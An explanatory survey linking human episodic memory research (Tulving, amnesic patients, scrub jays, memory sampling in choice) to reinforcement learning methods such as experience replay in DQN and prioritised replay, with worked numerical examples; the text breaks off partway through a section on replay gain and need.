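# Human episodic memory and mental time travel as models for agents that learn from past experience

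## Human episodic memory and the basics of reinforcement learning

Episodic memory is a person's memory of particular events, including where and when they happened. It differs from memory of general facts, such as the boiling point of water, which most people remember long after they have forgotten the lesson where they learned it. Someone who can recall last summer's holiday in detail can usually also imagine next summer's, and may use both to decide where to go.

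Since the 2010s, designers of artificial agents have drawn on psychology to build rough counterparts to parts of human episodic memory. An artificial agent is a program that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game or a web browser. Some agents record past experiences, then look up what happened last time or train on the old records again. Others, built on language models, write notes to themselves about what went wrong. In such agents, "episodic memory" means a store of individual past experiences and does not imply that the machine has an inner life. Many of these agents also use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

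### Remembering and knowing

The Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, quote his first definition of episodic memory as a system that "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events" and about how those events relate in time and space. One of his examples was the memory of meeting a retired sea captain who knew many jokes while on a summer holiday. He first described semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus", the knowledge of words and symbols that a person needs to use language, and later widened it to knowledge of the world in general. On his account, semantic memory does not record how a person acquired its contents.

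In 1972 Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory without claiming that the two were separate in any deep sense. By 1983 he was claiming that they were distinct systems, one of which could work without the other, and many colleagues objected. Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, reviews their objections, including that one system was enough to explain the findings and that facts are easier to retrieve than events simply because people practise them more. He conceded that behavioural experiments could rarely settle the matter, and looked instead to brain damage that takes away one kind of memory and spares the other.

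Tulving came to think that his first definition of episodic memory had left out the main feature. In 1985 he proposed that remembering involves a special awareness, which he called autonoetic, or self-knowing. A person who remembers an event is aware of having lived through it earlier in her own life. Noetic (knowing) awareness goes with semantic memory, as when someone thinks of Paris without being there or recalling a visit. Anoetic awareness goes with skills such as cycling and is limited to the present. To test for the difference between remembering and knowing, psychologists ask participants who recognise a word from a list whether they remember seeing it or just know that it was there.

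Tulving wrote, "No autonoesis, no mental time travel", but De Brigard argues in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness* that autonoesis lacks validity as a scientific construct and that episodic memory does not require it. There is some evidence that the feeling of remembering can be separated from the information remembered. Renoult and Rugg cite patients with damage to the side of the parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, whose memory judgements stay accurate while their confidence in them drops. Designers of agents have mostly followed Tulving's 1972 account, which describes episodic memory as dated records of events.

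### Amnesia and the imagined future

Tulving described autonoetic awareness in 1985 as covering the future as well as the past. In an influential 1997 paper, the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis called both directions mental time travel. Tulving had linked the two because of a patient known as K.C.

K.C. had a motorcycle accident in 1981, at the age of 30, that damaged many regions of his brain, including the medial temporal lobes. These contain the hippocampus, which stores new events quickly and on which episodic memory depends. His intelligence and language stayed normal, and he could play chess and the organ. He knew that his parents owned a summer cottage, could find it on a map of Ontario, and knew how long the drive took in weekend traffic. But Tulving (1988) reported that he could not recall anything that had ever happened to him, at the cottage or anywhere else,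 apart from the last minute or two. When asked what he would do later that day or the next day, he could not say.

*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* points out that the brain injuries of K.C. and a similar patient, D.B., were too widespread to show which part of the brain mattered. It also relates an anecdote about the famous amnesic patient H.M., whose surgeons had removed much of his medial temporal lobes to treat epilepsy. When asked in 1992 what he would do tomorrow, H.M. replied, "whatever is beneficial".

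Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues ran a proper experiment fifteen years later, reported in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007). They tested five men whose damage seemed confined to the hippocampus on both sides, and ten healthy men, two matched to each patient in age, education and IQ. Each man heard ten short cues. Seven described everyday settings, such as lying on a tropical beach or standing in a museum, and three concerned his own possible future, such as the coming weekend. He was asked to make up something new rather than describe a memory, and to say everything he could see, hear and feel. A printed card reminded him of the cue.

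The researchers counted the details in each description and combined them with several ratings into an index of richness from 0 to 60.

| Measure (group mean) | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Overall richness, 0 to 60 | 27.54 | 45.06 |
| References to spatial layout | 2.38 | 5.28 |
| Spatial coherence index | 0.10 | 3.68 |
| Scorer's rating of quality, 0 to 10 | 3.88 | 7.13 |
| Participant's own sense of being there, 1 to 5 | 3.46 | 3.65 |

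The spatial coherence index was based on which statements the men picked as true of what they had imagined, such as "it was a collection of separate images". The patients' scenes were fragmented, although they found the task no harder than the controls did and felt about as present in the scenes. A lack of material didn't explain the fragmentation, since one patient did no better when the researchers gave him photographs, sounds and smells that suited the scene. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting for the details of an experience, whether real or imagined.

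The study had only five patients, and the main scorer knew who they were, although a second scorer who did not know gave similar marks to the two participants they checked. The more interesting difficulty is that one patient, P01, imagined as well as anyone despite being densely amnesic, so rich imagining cannot require an intact memory for events. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) followed up P01 and Jon, a second amnesic patient who could imagine well. Each had lost half the volume of his hippocampi, but the remaining tissue was active during brain scans, which may explain why they could still imagine. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* reports that a third patient, H.C., could also imagine the future. Larry Squire and colleagues reported in 2010 that even patients with hippocampal damage acquired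 in adulthood could imagine future events normally, a finding that Maguire and Hassabis disputed.

There are two explanations for the link between recall and imagination. According to the scene-construction theory, both need the hippocampus to assemble a coherent place, and the patients can no longer do this. According to the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, the patients lack the pieces of remembered events that people use to build imagined futures. P01 and Jon fit the scene-construction theory more easily, since they imagined well despite having few memories to draw on. General knowledge matters too, and memories of past events are evidently not enough for imagining the future. Renoult and Rugg describe patients with semantic dementia, a disease that wears away knowledge of facts and meanings. These patients struggle to construct new future scenes even though their memory for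 events is fairly good.

### Why recall is a reconstruction

In a 1972 chapter, Tulving described episodic memory as a more or less faithful record of experience, but by 1983 he had changed his mind. In his later account, a stored trace has no effect until there is a cue, such as a question or a smell. What comes to mind then depends on the trace, the cue, general knowledge and the person's current state, so the same trace can produce somewhat different memories on different days.

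Psychologists can produce the resulting errors on demand. In the Deese-Roediger-McDermott procedure, participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later report having seen "sleep", which was not on the list. Daniel Schacter, Donna Rose Addis and others see such errors as a side effect of a memory system that also lets people imagine the future. The future never repeats the past exactly, so imagining it requires taking old scenes apart and recombining the pieces. A memory system that allows this will sometimes combine the wrong pieces during recall.

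The idea that episodic memory exists to help people imagine the future is attractive, and Suddendorf and Corballis supported it with an evolutionary argument that a memory system can only have been selected for what it did for later survival. Boyle and Brown (2024), in *Why might animals remember?*, doubt that this argument gets very far, because every useful trait brings later benefits without being about the future. They also ask why a brain that needed raw material for imagining would store whole events, when it could store the parts separately, ready for use. People's memories are often accurate and roughly dated, and material for imagining needs to be neither. Amnesic patients who cannot imagine their own future also still weigh a small reward now against a larger one later much as healthy people do.

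The errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the process that produces a false memory of "sleep" probably also helps people recall the words that were on the list. Boyle and Brown compare it to vision, which people rightly trust despite visual illusions. Their objections count against the view that imagining the future is the only or main purpose of episodic memory, but allow that it is one use among several, perhaps a late one. Learning is another possible purpose, and the one that has mattered most to people who build agents.

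### The dispute over animals

Tulving thought episodic memory was probably unique to humans. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson challenged that in 1998 with an experiment on scrub jays, North American birds that bury food and dig it up later. The jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Clayton and Dickinson controlled what the birds could bury, where, and when. The birds searched for worms if they had buried them recently, and for peanuts if the worms had had time to decay. This requires some record of what is buried, where, and for how long. Jays also change their search if they find that a food has spoiled sooner than expected, and they take account of which other birds were watching when they hid food.

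Later work tested whether jays plan for the future. Raby and colleagues found that scrub jays stored seeds where they had previously received only dog kibble, and kibble where they had received only seeds, as if to add variety to the breakfast they expected there. Similar studies with Canada jays and Eurasian jays did not find this.

The main reply is that jays do behave this way but do not relive the past. A jay might know that there are three-day-old worms beside the oak just as a person knows his date of birth, without re-experiencing anything. Tulving took this view, and Clayton and Dickinson themselves wrote cautiously of "episodic-like" memory. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack have suggested that simpler mechanisms could produce the same searches, though Boyle and Brown doubt that these would explain how flexibly jays adjust to the time that has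 passed. If episodic memory requires re-experiencing the past, as Tulving held after 1985, the jays' searches will not settle whether they have it.

### A fast store and a slow learner

Most decisions call for a good general picture of the world, so it is not obvious why a brain should keep memories of single events. One explanation came from a failure of artificial neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each example to bring the output closer to the right one. Because every example uses the same weights, the network can generalise to new cases, but it can also forget what it learned from earlier examples.

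Training a network on a new lesson can undo an old one, even when the network has only two weights. In this example, the inputs are x₁ and x₂, and the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In lesson A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Starting from weights of zero, training brings both to 0.5, which gives the correct output. In lesson B, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0, and the correct output is 0. Training on B alone lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The network now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen to 0.5. Alternating between A and B during training avoids this loss, because it leads to w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, which give the correct output for both lessons.

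Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, occurs when a neural network loses what it learned earlier while learning something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a network that learned to add 1 to other numbers and then lost that knowledge while learning to add 2.

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used this failure to explain why the brain has two ways of learning, a theory now known as complementary learning systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly from many examples in mixed order, which lets it extract what they have in common. The hippocampus stores a single event at once and gives even similar events distinct patterns of activity, so that they stay separate. It later reactivates these patterns, a process called replay, so the cortex receives new material interleaved with old. In one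 simulation, they used a network already trained on facts about plants and animals. When they trained it repeatedly on only the new facts about the penguin, a bird that swims, it learned them quickly but damaged its knowledge of other creatures. Mixing the new facts with the old ones slowed learning but did little damage.

K.C. fits the theory reasonably well. After his accident he still remembered what he had learned at school, which his cortex had long since absorbed, but he had great difficulty learning new facts of any kind. Other findings fit less well. Renoult and Rugg note that people can sometimes learn the meaning of a new word from a single exposure, which is faster than a slow-learning cortex should allow. Hassabis and colleagues saw their result as a difficulty for the traditional view that the cortex eventually takes over from the hippocampus. If the cortex holds a general idea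 of a beach, patients should be able to imagine one without the hippocampus, but four of their five patients could not do so properly. The computational point about overwriting still holds for any network that learns by small changes to shared weights, regardless of how the brain works.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice between speed and steadiness. An agent starts in a state, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In a video game, the state is roughly the picture on the screen. The agent takes an action, such as moving left, and receives a new state and a reward, which is a number that may be zero or negative. One run of the task from start to end is called an episode, which can be confusing here because psychologists use the same word for one remembered event.

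A move that earns nothing now may win the game later, so the agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward after the action, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives as r₃ adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps adds about 37 per cent of its value to the return.

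The value of a state is the return the agent expects from it. The value of an action in a given state, usually written Q, is the return the agent expects after taking that action there. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Under one common policy, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q but occasionally picks one at random, in case it has missed a better one.

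The agent has to learn the Q values from experience. In the simplest case a single reward follows the action at once and ends the matter, and the update is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q, called the prediction error, is how much better or worse things went than the agent expected. The learning rate, α, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest result. Suppose Q is 2, the agent receives a reward of 10, and α is 0.1. The new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 2.8. A second reward of 10 raises it to 3.52. The agent needs 22 such rewards to close nine-tenths of the original gap between Q and 10.

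A person who had won 10 once would probably not need 22 repetitions to try the same thing again. Setting α to 1 would make the agent equally quick, but Q would then always equal the latest result. For example, a slot machine that pays 10 on one pull in ten and nothing otherwise is worth 1 a pull on average, but an agent with α = 1 would value it at either 10 or 0. A small α averages out the luck but requires a lot of experience. It also merges each event into a running average, so Q keeps no record of what happened on any one occasion.

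When rewards come late, the agent usually replaces r in the update with r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. This method, called Q-learning, lets the agent update values before the episode ends, but a reward is slow to affect the values of earlier actions. Suppose a corridor is ten actions long, with a reward at the far end, and all values start at zero. The first run changes only the value of the last action, the second changes the value of the action before it, and the value of the first action doesn't change until the tenth run.

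An agent that works in this way is model-free, meaning that it stores how good its actions have been but does not represent what they lead to. A model-based agent learns which state follows which action and chooses by looking ahead. The two respond differently when something changes. A commuter who knows the road map and hears that a bridge has closed can choose another route before leaving home. A model-free commuter would have to drive to the bridge, probably several times, before she stopped taking her usual turning. Like the commuter with the map, rats that have explored a maze without reward can use what they learned once food appears. However, looking ahead takes computation at the moment of choice, and errors in the model add up over a long plan.

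Stored episodes give an agent a further option, because it can keep the individual experience that the running average throws away and decide later what to do with it. Boyle and Brown survey several ways in which this might help a learner. They caution that an algorithm's success does not reveal which algorithm a brain uses, so a borrowed idea may work very well in a machine and still be wrong about people. The functions that designers have borrowed are chiefly these:

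- finding a similar past situation and repeating the action that turned out best in it, which researchers call episodic control;
- training again on stored experiences, mixed with new ones, to get more from each and to protect earlier learning;
- going back to an earlier action when its result finally arrives, and giving it the credit or the blame;
- recalling a past event in detail, including details that seemed unimportant at the time;
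- using old experience to plan for a goal the agent did not have when it gathered that experience;
- drawing general lessons from many stored events, in the network's weights or in written notes.

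## How people use single past events when they choose

Someone choosing a restaurant can go by a general sense of how good each one has been, or can recall one particular evening. A running average of past rewards captures only the general sense. Most research on how people learn from reward relied on such averages, although Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan had argued in 2007 that a brain could also choose by looking up stored episodes. Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) tested the two ideas against each other in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*.

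### Averaging and sampling

The update rule Q ← Q + α(r − Q) is the same as Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q. The latest reward gets a weight of α, and everything before it shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. Writing out the old Q in the same way, over and over, gives

Q = αr₀ + α(1 − α)r₁ + α(1 − α)²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the latest reward from an option, r₁ the one before it, and so on. A reward from i choices back has weight α(1 − α)^i. The remaining weight goes to the estimate the person started with.

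The sampling model keeps the individual rewards instead of Q. At each choice, it draws one past reward at random for each option and treats that reward as the option's value. The probability of drawing the reward from i choices back is α(1 − α)^i, the same weight that the running average gives it. The two models therefore give the same value on average, but the sampler's estimate changes from one choice to the next even when there are no new rewards.

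Suppose α is 0.5, the starting estimate is 0, and a slot machine has paid 10, 0 and 10 on its three pulls so far. From newest to oldest, the rewards have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which leaves 0.125 for the starting estimate. The running average is 5 + 0 + 1.25 = 6.25. The sampler draws a 10 with probability 0.625 and a 0 otherwise, which also averages 6.25. If the alternative is a certain 6, someone who always takes the higher running average will choose the machine every time, while a sampler will choose it 62.5 per cent of the time.

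Old events also affect the running average and the sampler differently. With the same α, a reward of 1,000 from ten choices back has a weight of 1/2,048 in the running average, so it adds about half a point. The sampler has a 1 in 2,048 chance of drawing that reward, and when it does, its estimate for the machine is 1,000.

### Four slot machines

Bornstein and colleagues first reanalyzed data from a 2006 study by Nathaniel Daw and others. Twenty people had each made 300 choices among four slot machines that paid 0 to 100 points, with average payouts that drifted over time. The researchers fitted both models to each person's choices. Both models had the same three adjustable settings, which were the amount of randomness in choosing, the tendency to repeat the previous choice, and α.

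The sampling model fitted better for all 20 people. The average log Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model explains the data than another, was 8.9, or odds of roughly 7,000 to 1 for a typical participant. Versions that averaged several sampled rewards did no better than the version that drew one. Some participants made their choices in a brain scanner. The sampling model also better explained their brain activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracks the value of the chosen option, and in the nucleus accumbens, which tracks prediction errors.

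However, the winning model drew mostly on very recent events. With the average fitted α of 0.73, it would use the latest reward from a machine 73 per cent of the time and the one before that 20 per cent of the time. A person could behave much like this by keeping the last payout from each machine in mind, without recalling any particular pull.

There is some evidence that people value the option they just chose by its latest reward alone. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write and revise short programs that predict choices. One of their five datasets came from people choosing among four options for 1 to 100 points. In the programs that fitted these people's choices, the latest reward replaced the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options drifted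 towards the recent average reward. If people learn this way, a high reward on the last trial should make them repeat their choice, but high rewards before that should make them switch, because those rewards raised the other options' values and no longer count towards the current one. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data and found this pattern.

Under the sampling model, by contrast, an old reward should still occasionally count in favor of the option that produced it. The two studies used different data, so the later one doesn't overturn the earlier. But Bornstein and colleagues' first experiment is stronger evidence against the running average than for the use of memories of individual events, because they could not observe which trials, if any, participants were recalling.

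### Reminding people of an old choice

The second experiment dealt with this problem by choosing the memory for the participants. They now chose between two slot machines, one red and one blue, and each choice won or lost $5. The chance of winning on each machine drifted between 30 and 70 per cent. After every choice, the machine issued a "ticket", a photograph of an everyday object that was unique to that trial. Participants made 130 choices, and 32 times along the way they were shown a photograph and asked whether it was one of their tickets. On 26 of these occasions it was, and it came from an average of 39 trials earlier.

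People reminded of a win on the blue machine became more likely to choose blue next, and people reminded of a loss there became more likely to choose red. If they had relied on running averages, the reminder should not have changed their choices, because the old reward would have had almost no weight by then and the question gave no new information about either machine. The reminder had about as much influence as a reward received two or three trials earlier. The sampling model, with an extra setting for how often people used the reminded trial, fitted better than the running average for 19 of the 21 participants.

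Thirty people took part, but the researchers excluded seven for choosing the same machine more than 90 per cent of the time and two for poor memory of the tickets. The remaining 21 had reason to memorise each trial, because their pay depended partly on a later test of which machine and amount went with each ticket. The instructions also suggested sorting the tickets into imaginary pockets, left or right for the machine and front or back for the amount. Such reminders may influence people much less when they are not trying to remember their choices.

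Alternatively, the photograph may have reminded people of the old reward, and they then adjusted a running average as though they had just received it again. Bornstein and colleagues also fitted a model of this kind, but the comparison was inconclusive. Their experiment shows that recalling one event can change the next choice, but not whether people work out values from events when they choose or use remembered events to update an average.

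More recent work has tried to observe the recall itself. When people remember something they saw on a screen, they tend to look at the place where it appeared. Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026), in *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, tracked people's eyes as they made decisions in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had had experiences relevant to the decision, and where they looked shaped their choice. This suggests that at least some of the recall happens while people are deciding.

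### When one event is worth more than an average

Running averages work well for choosing between slot machines, because the same few options come up hundreds of times. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw argued in a 2017 review, *Reinforcement learning and episodic memory in humans and animals*, that most of life is harder. Even if a situation has only twenty features, each present or absent, there are over a million possible combinations, and a person will meet almost none of them twice. A learner who keeps a separate average for each combination will usually have no data for the one she needs. If she remembers the events themselves, she can guess from how the most similar ones turned out, even if she has only one to go on.

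Averaging also requires deciding what to average. A diner who remembers only how much he enjoyed each restaurant cannot work out which would suit a guest in a wheelchair. If he remembers particular evenings, he may recall the steps at the door, even though they didn't matter to him then. Nicholas and Mattar's central argument in *Episodic memory facilitates flexible decision-making via access to detailed events* is that people rarely know in advance which details will matter, so it helps to keep detailed memories and consult them when a need arises.

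The drawback of relying on a single event is that luck may have affected its outcome. If people use single events and averages sensibly, they should rely on single events until their averages become dependable, and then switch to the averages.

*Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* (Nicholas, Daw and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 254 people played a card game online. On each turn, a player chose between cards from two coloured decks and won up to a dollar. At any time, one deck was lucky and paid 63 cents on average, while the other paid 37 cents. The lucky deck changed every 10 turns on average in one half of the game and every 20 in the other. Each card also showed an object. An object the player had chosen could come back once, 9 to 30 turns later, and would be worth the same amount as before. A player could therefore choose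 by the average for the deck's colour or by remembering what the object had been worth.

People used both. When a good object turned up on the bad deck, or a bad object on the good deck, their choices followed the object more often in the half of the game where luck changed faster. They also relied more on objects just after a change, when they had reason to doubt their averages. Choices that followed the object took longer, as one might expect if people had to retrieve a memory. A second group of 223 people showed the same effects.

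This is better evidence for the use of single events than the task with four slot machines, because players had to remember dozens of objects, each seen once, for far longer than they could hold them all in mind. However, players knew that remembering the objects would help them. Nicholas and colleagues also accept that a single learning system might produce the same results by shifting its attention between colour and object, though they think separate memory systems are more likely.

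### Judgements that go beyond recall

If people judge things by the events they recall, what they recall should predict their judgements. Older research suggested that it does. People who look back on a holiday or a painful medical procedure give extra weight to its most intense moment and its end, and extreme and recent events are also easier to remember. But few researchers had compared recall and judgement item by item.

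Mason, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, gave participants sequences of seven two-digit numbers representing amounts of an invented currency. After each sequence, participants had 15 seconds to type all the numbers they could remember. They also bid for another draw from the same sequence, under rules that made it best to bid what they thought the draw was worth. The order of the recall and bidding tasks was reversed half the time.

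The researchers compared their main models on the 33 people who completed every trial. The plain average of all seven numbers predicted the bids far better than the average of the numbers people recalled, with odds of about 4 trillion to 1. A running average weighted towards recent numbers predicted them even less well. When people bid after the recall test, the average of the recalled numbers was the better predictor, with odds of about 11 to 1. Mason and colleagues suspect that the test itself caused this, since typing out some of the numbers is rather like seeing them again.

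They conclude that people don't rely only on distinct remembered episodes to evaluate things. That seems right for this task, although what people can type in 15 seconds is an imperfect record of what comes to mind when they bid. The task also makes it fairly easy to form an impression of the average along the way, because there are seven numbers and people know the question. In a more detailed analysis, a mixture of the recalled numbers and the full average best described 23 of the 33 people. Together with the card game results, this makes it hard to defend a theory that people always sample or that they never do.

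### Options that people have forgotten

A sampler also needs a value for an option when nothing about it comes to mind. Bornstein and colleagues' model used a neutral starting value, but Sebastian Gluth and his colleagues have found that people assign forgotten options a lower value. In their task, participants learn where each of several snacks is on a screen, do something distracting, and then choose between two locations without seeing the snacks. Afterwards they say which snack was where. When people have forgotten one of the two snacks, they tend to choose the one they remember, even if they like it less than the average snack, and turn it down only if they really dislike it.

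Mechera-Ostrovsky and Gluth (2018), in *Memory Beliefs Drive the Memory Bias on Value-based Decisions*, asked whether people assume that things they have forgotten weren't very good. They tested 90 people and analysed data from 64. Participants believed they were more likely to remember snacks they liked, and those who believed this more strongly showed a stronger bias towards choosing remembered snacks. The belief was partly correct, since people did remember their favourites better, but forgotten snacks were only about a tenth of a standard deviation worse than average. Correcting for this difference reduced the bias by about 7 per cent, so most of it was a mistake.

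*Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* (Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues, 2022) reviews five studies of the bias toward remembered options and reports that it is weaker when people are trying to avoid losses. This fits the general finding that people avoid uncertainty when they stand to gain and accept more of it when they stand to lose. Response times suggest that people assign the forgotten snack a low default value and compare the remembered one with it, rather than sometimes simply picking whatever they remember. These findings are compatible with sampling, but they show that failing to retrieve a memory can also influence a choice.

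### Which events stay in memory

People also remember some events better than others before any choice comes up. Woitow, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 79 young adults in *Shared effects of one's own and others' experiences during reinforcement learning*. Each trial offered a prize of 1 to 100 points, at the risk of losing 10. Participants then saw a picture of something animate or inanimate, and this category indicated how likely the prize was. They either decided whether to gamble or watched a simulated player decide, and then saw the result. Afterwards, they took a surprise memory test on the pictures.

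People remembered pictures better from trials on which they or the other player had gambled. The researchers had also expected better memory for pictures that raised a participant's hopes of winning (a positive prediction error), but their planned test found no direct effect. In an exploratory analysis, people remembered such pictures better if someone had gambled, though the effects were small. Surprise at the result made no difference to memory, perhaps because the result came after the picture.

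*Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory* (Qasim, Panov and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer link in neurosurgical patients who played a gambling game while electrodes recorded from inside their brains. Better-than-expected rewards predicted which of the accompanying images the patients would later recognise.

Both studies tested memory for pictures rather than for winnings. If pleasant surprises also make people remember winnings better, people who judge a gamble by sampling from memory will tend to overrate it. Suppose a machine pays 10 on half its pulls and nothing on the rest, and a player is twice as likely to remember a win as a pull that pays nothing. Two-thirds of the pulls she remembers will be wins, so if she samples those memories at random, they will average about 6.7, while the machine pays an average of 5.

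## Experience replay in the brain and in Deep Q-Networks

Someone choosing between slot machines can recall an old win and use that memory to decide. A learner can also replay stored events between choices, so that its value estimates improve before the next choice. This kind of replay was the first use of stored events to make a large difference in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

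### Rats asleep and awake

The rat hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Wilson and McNaughton (1994) recorded between 49 and 74 hippocampal cells at once in each of three rats, while the rats looked for food and during about 20 minutes of sleep before and after. Cells with overlapping places fired together during the search, and they fired together more in the sleep afterward than in the sleep before. Cells that had been active in different places showed no such increase, so the effect was not just due to active cells staying active. It was strongest during ripples, brief bursts of synchronised activity, and faded over tens of minutes.

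This experiment showed only which cells fired together, although people often cite it as proof that sleeping rats replay their routes. In *Replay of Neuronal Firing Sequences in Rat Hippocampus During Sleep*, Skaggs and McNaughton (1996) reported that activity during sleep also reflected the order in which the cells had fired earlier. In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson found backward replay in awake rats. When a rat stopped at the end of a track, its place cells fired again in a rapid burst, starting with those for the place where it stood and working back along its route.

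Replaying steps in reverse order is useful to a learner. In the ten-action corridor described earlier, a Q-learning agent needed ten runs before the reward at the far end affected the value of the first action. Suppose the agent stores the ten steps of its first run and then repeats the updates from memory in reverse order, with a learning rate of 1. The run itself has already updated the last action, so nine replays carry the reward's value back to the start. If the agent draws stored steps at random, only one of the ten can change a value at any given moment, so it will need about 90 draws. Nine more runs would take as many updates, but the agent can replay steps without moving.

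### How the Deep Q-Network learns

In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), an agent that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. The same screen rarely comes up twice, so a table with one Q value per situation would be useless. DQN instead has a neural network that takes in the last four frames and outputs a Q value for every joystick action. It learns as follows:

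1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q value, or occasionally a random one.
2. It stores the resulting transition, which consists of the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The store, called a replay buffer, keeps the latest million transitions and discards older ones.
3. After every four new transitions, it draws 32 from the buffer at random.
4. For each of these it computes a target, y = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′). Here Q⁻ is an older copy of the network. If the game ended at that step, the target is just r.
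5. It adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring Q(s, a) closer to y.
6. After every 10,000 updates, it copies the current weights into Q⁻.

If r is 1, γ is 0.99 and the older copy gives the best next action a value of 5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. A network that outputs 5 for this action has a prediction error of 0.95. Since the agent draws 32 transitions for every four it adds, it uses each transition eight times on average.

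The random draws matter because successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and training on them in order would risk catastrophic forgetting. The agent's own behaviour makes this worse. If it starts to favour moving left, nearly all its new frames will come from the left of the screen, and the network may forget what it learned on the right. A random batch mixes situations from many stages of play. Old transitions remain usable because each records what followed an action, which stays true however much the agent's policy changes.

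The older copy of the network addresses a different source of instability. Without it, every update would also shift the targets, and errors could compound. DeepMind's researchers tested both replay and the older copy on five games, training on 10 million frames, a fifth of the usual amount.

| Game (best average score) | Replay and older copy | Replay only | Older copy only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
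| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Replay made the larger difference in every game except Seaquest. In Breakout, the agent scored very little without it. The scores do not separate the benefit of shuffling transitions from the benefit of using each one several times.

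DeepMind's researchers described replay as biologically inspired, and the theory of complementary learning systems gives the same reason for mixing old events with new ones. But the method is two years older than the best-known rat data, Wilson and McNaughton's recordings. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) credit it to Long-Ji Lin, who published it in 1992.

### Replaying surprising events more often

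DQN draws every stored transition with equal probability, although the agent can learn little more from most of them. Schaul and colleagues illustrate this inefficiency with a task called Blind Cliffwalk, in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions several times in a row, and a single wrong choice ends the episode. With ten choices, random play succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so the one useful transition is stored among many from failed attempts. An agent that replayed the most helpful transition each time, selected using knowledge that no real agent would have, learned exponentially faster than one that drew at random.

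Their practical substitute is the size of the prediction error when the agent last replayed the transition. The probability of drawing transition i is

P(i) = pᵢᶜ / Σₖ pₖᶜ

where pᵢ is the size of the error plus a small constant, and the sum runs over all stored transitions. The exponent c sets how strongly surprise counts. With c = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and with c = 0.6, the value used for Atari, a transition with ten times the error of another comes up about four times as often. New transitions get the highest priority so that the agent replays them at least once.

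An agent that replays surprising transitions more often than others learns a distorted picture of its rewards. The earlier slot machine pays 10 on one pull in ten, so the correct estimate is 1 per pull. If an agent stores ten typical pulls and replays them in proportion to their current errors, it replays the single win too often, and its estimate settles at 2.5. A person who remembers wins better than losses has a similar bias. Schaul and colleagues correct the agent's bias by shrinking the updates from transitions that it draws often. They apply the correction only partly at first and fully by the end of training, because they think a small bias does little harm while everything else is still changing.

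Prioritised replay improved DQN's score on 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48 to 106 per cent, where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester's score. The gain over Double DQN, a later version that overestimates values less, was smaller, from 111 to 128 per cent across 57 games, but the agent matched Double DQN's final performance in well under half the training. The method suits Atari games because they involve almost no chance. When rewards are noisy, a large prediction error may only reflect bad luck, and an agent could keep replaying events from which it can learn nothing.

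### Gain and need

Replaying even a surprising memory is useless if it would not change what the agent does, or if the memory concerns a place the agent will never return to. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw based a theory of hippocampal replay on this point in 2018. *Exploring replay* traces the parts of their theory to two older methods from computer science, one that learns from simulated experience and one that starts by updating the values that have changed most. According to the theory, the most useful memory to replay is the one with the highest product of gain (how much replaying it would improve the agent's choices) and need (how much the agent can expect to be in that place again).

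Gain is the extra return the agent would get on each visit to a state because the replay changed its choice there:

Gain = Σₐ Q_new(s, a) × [π_new(a) − π_old(a)]

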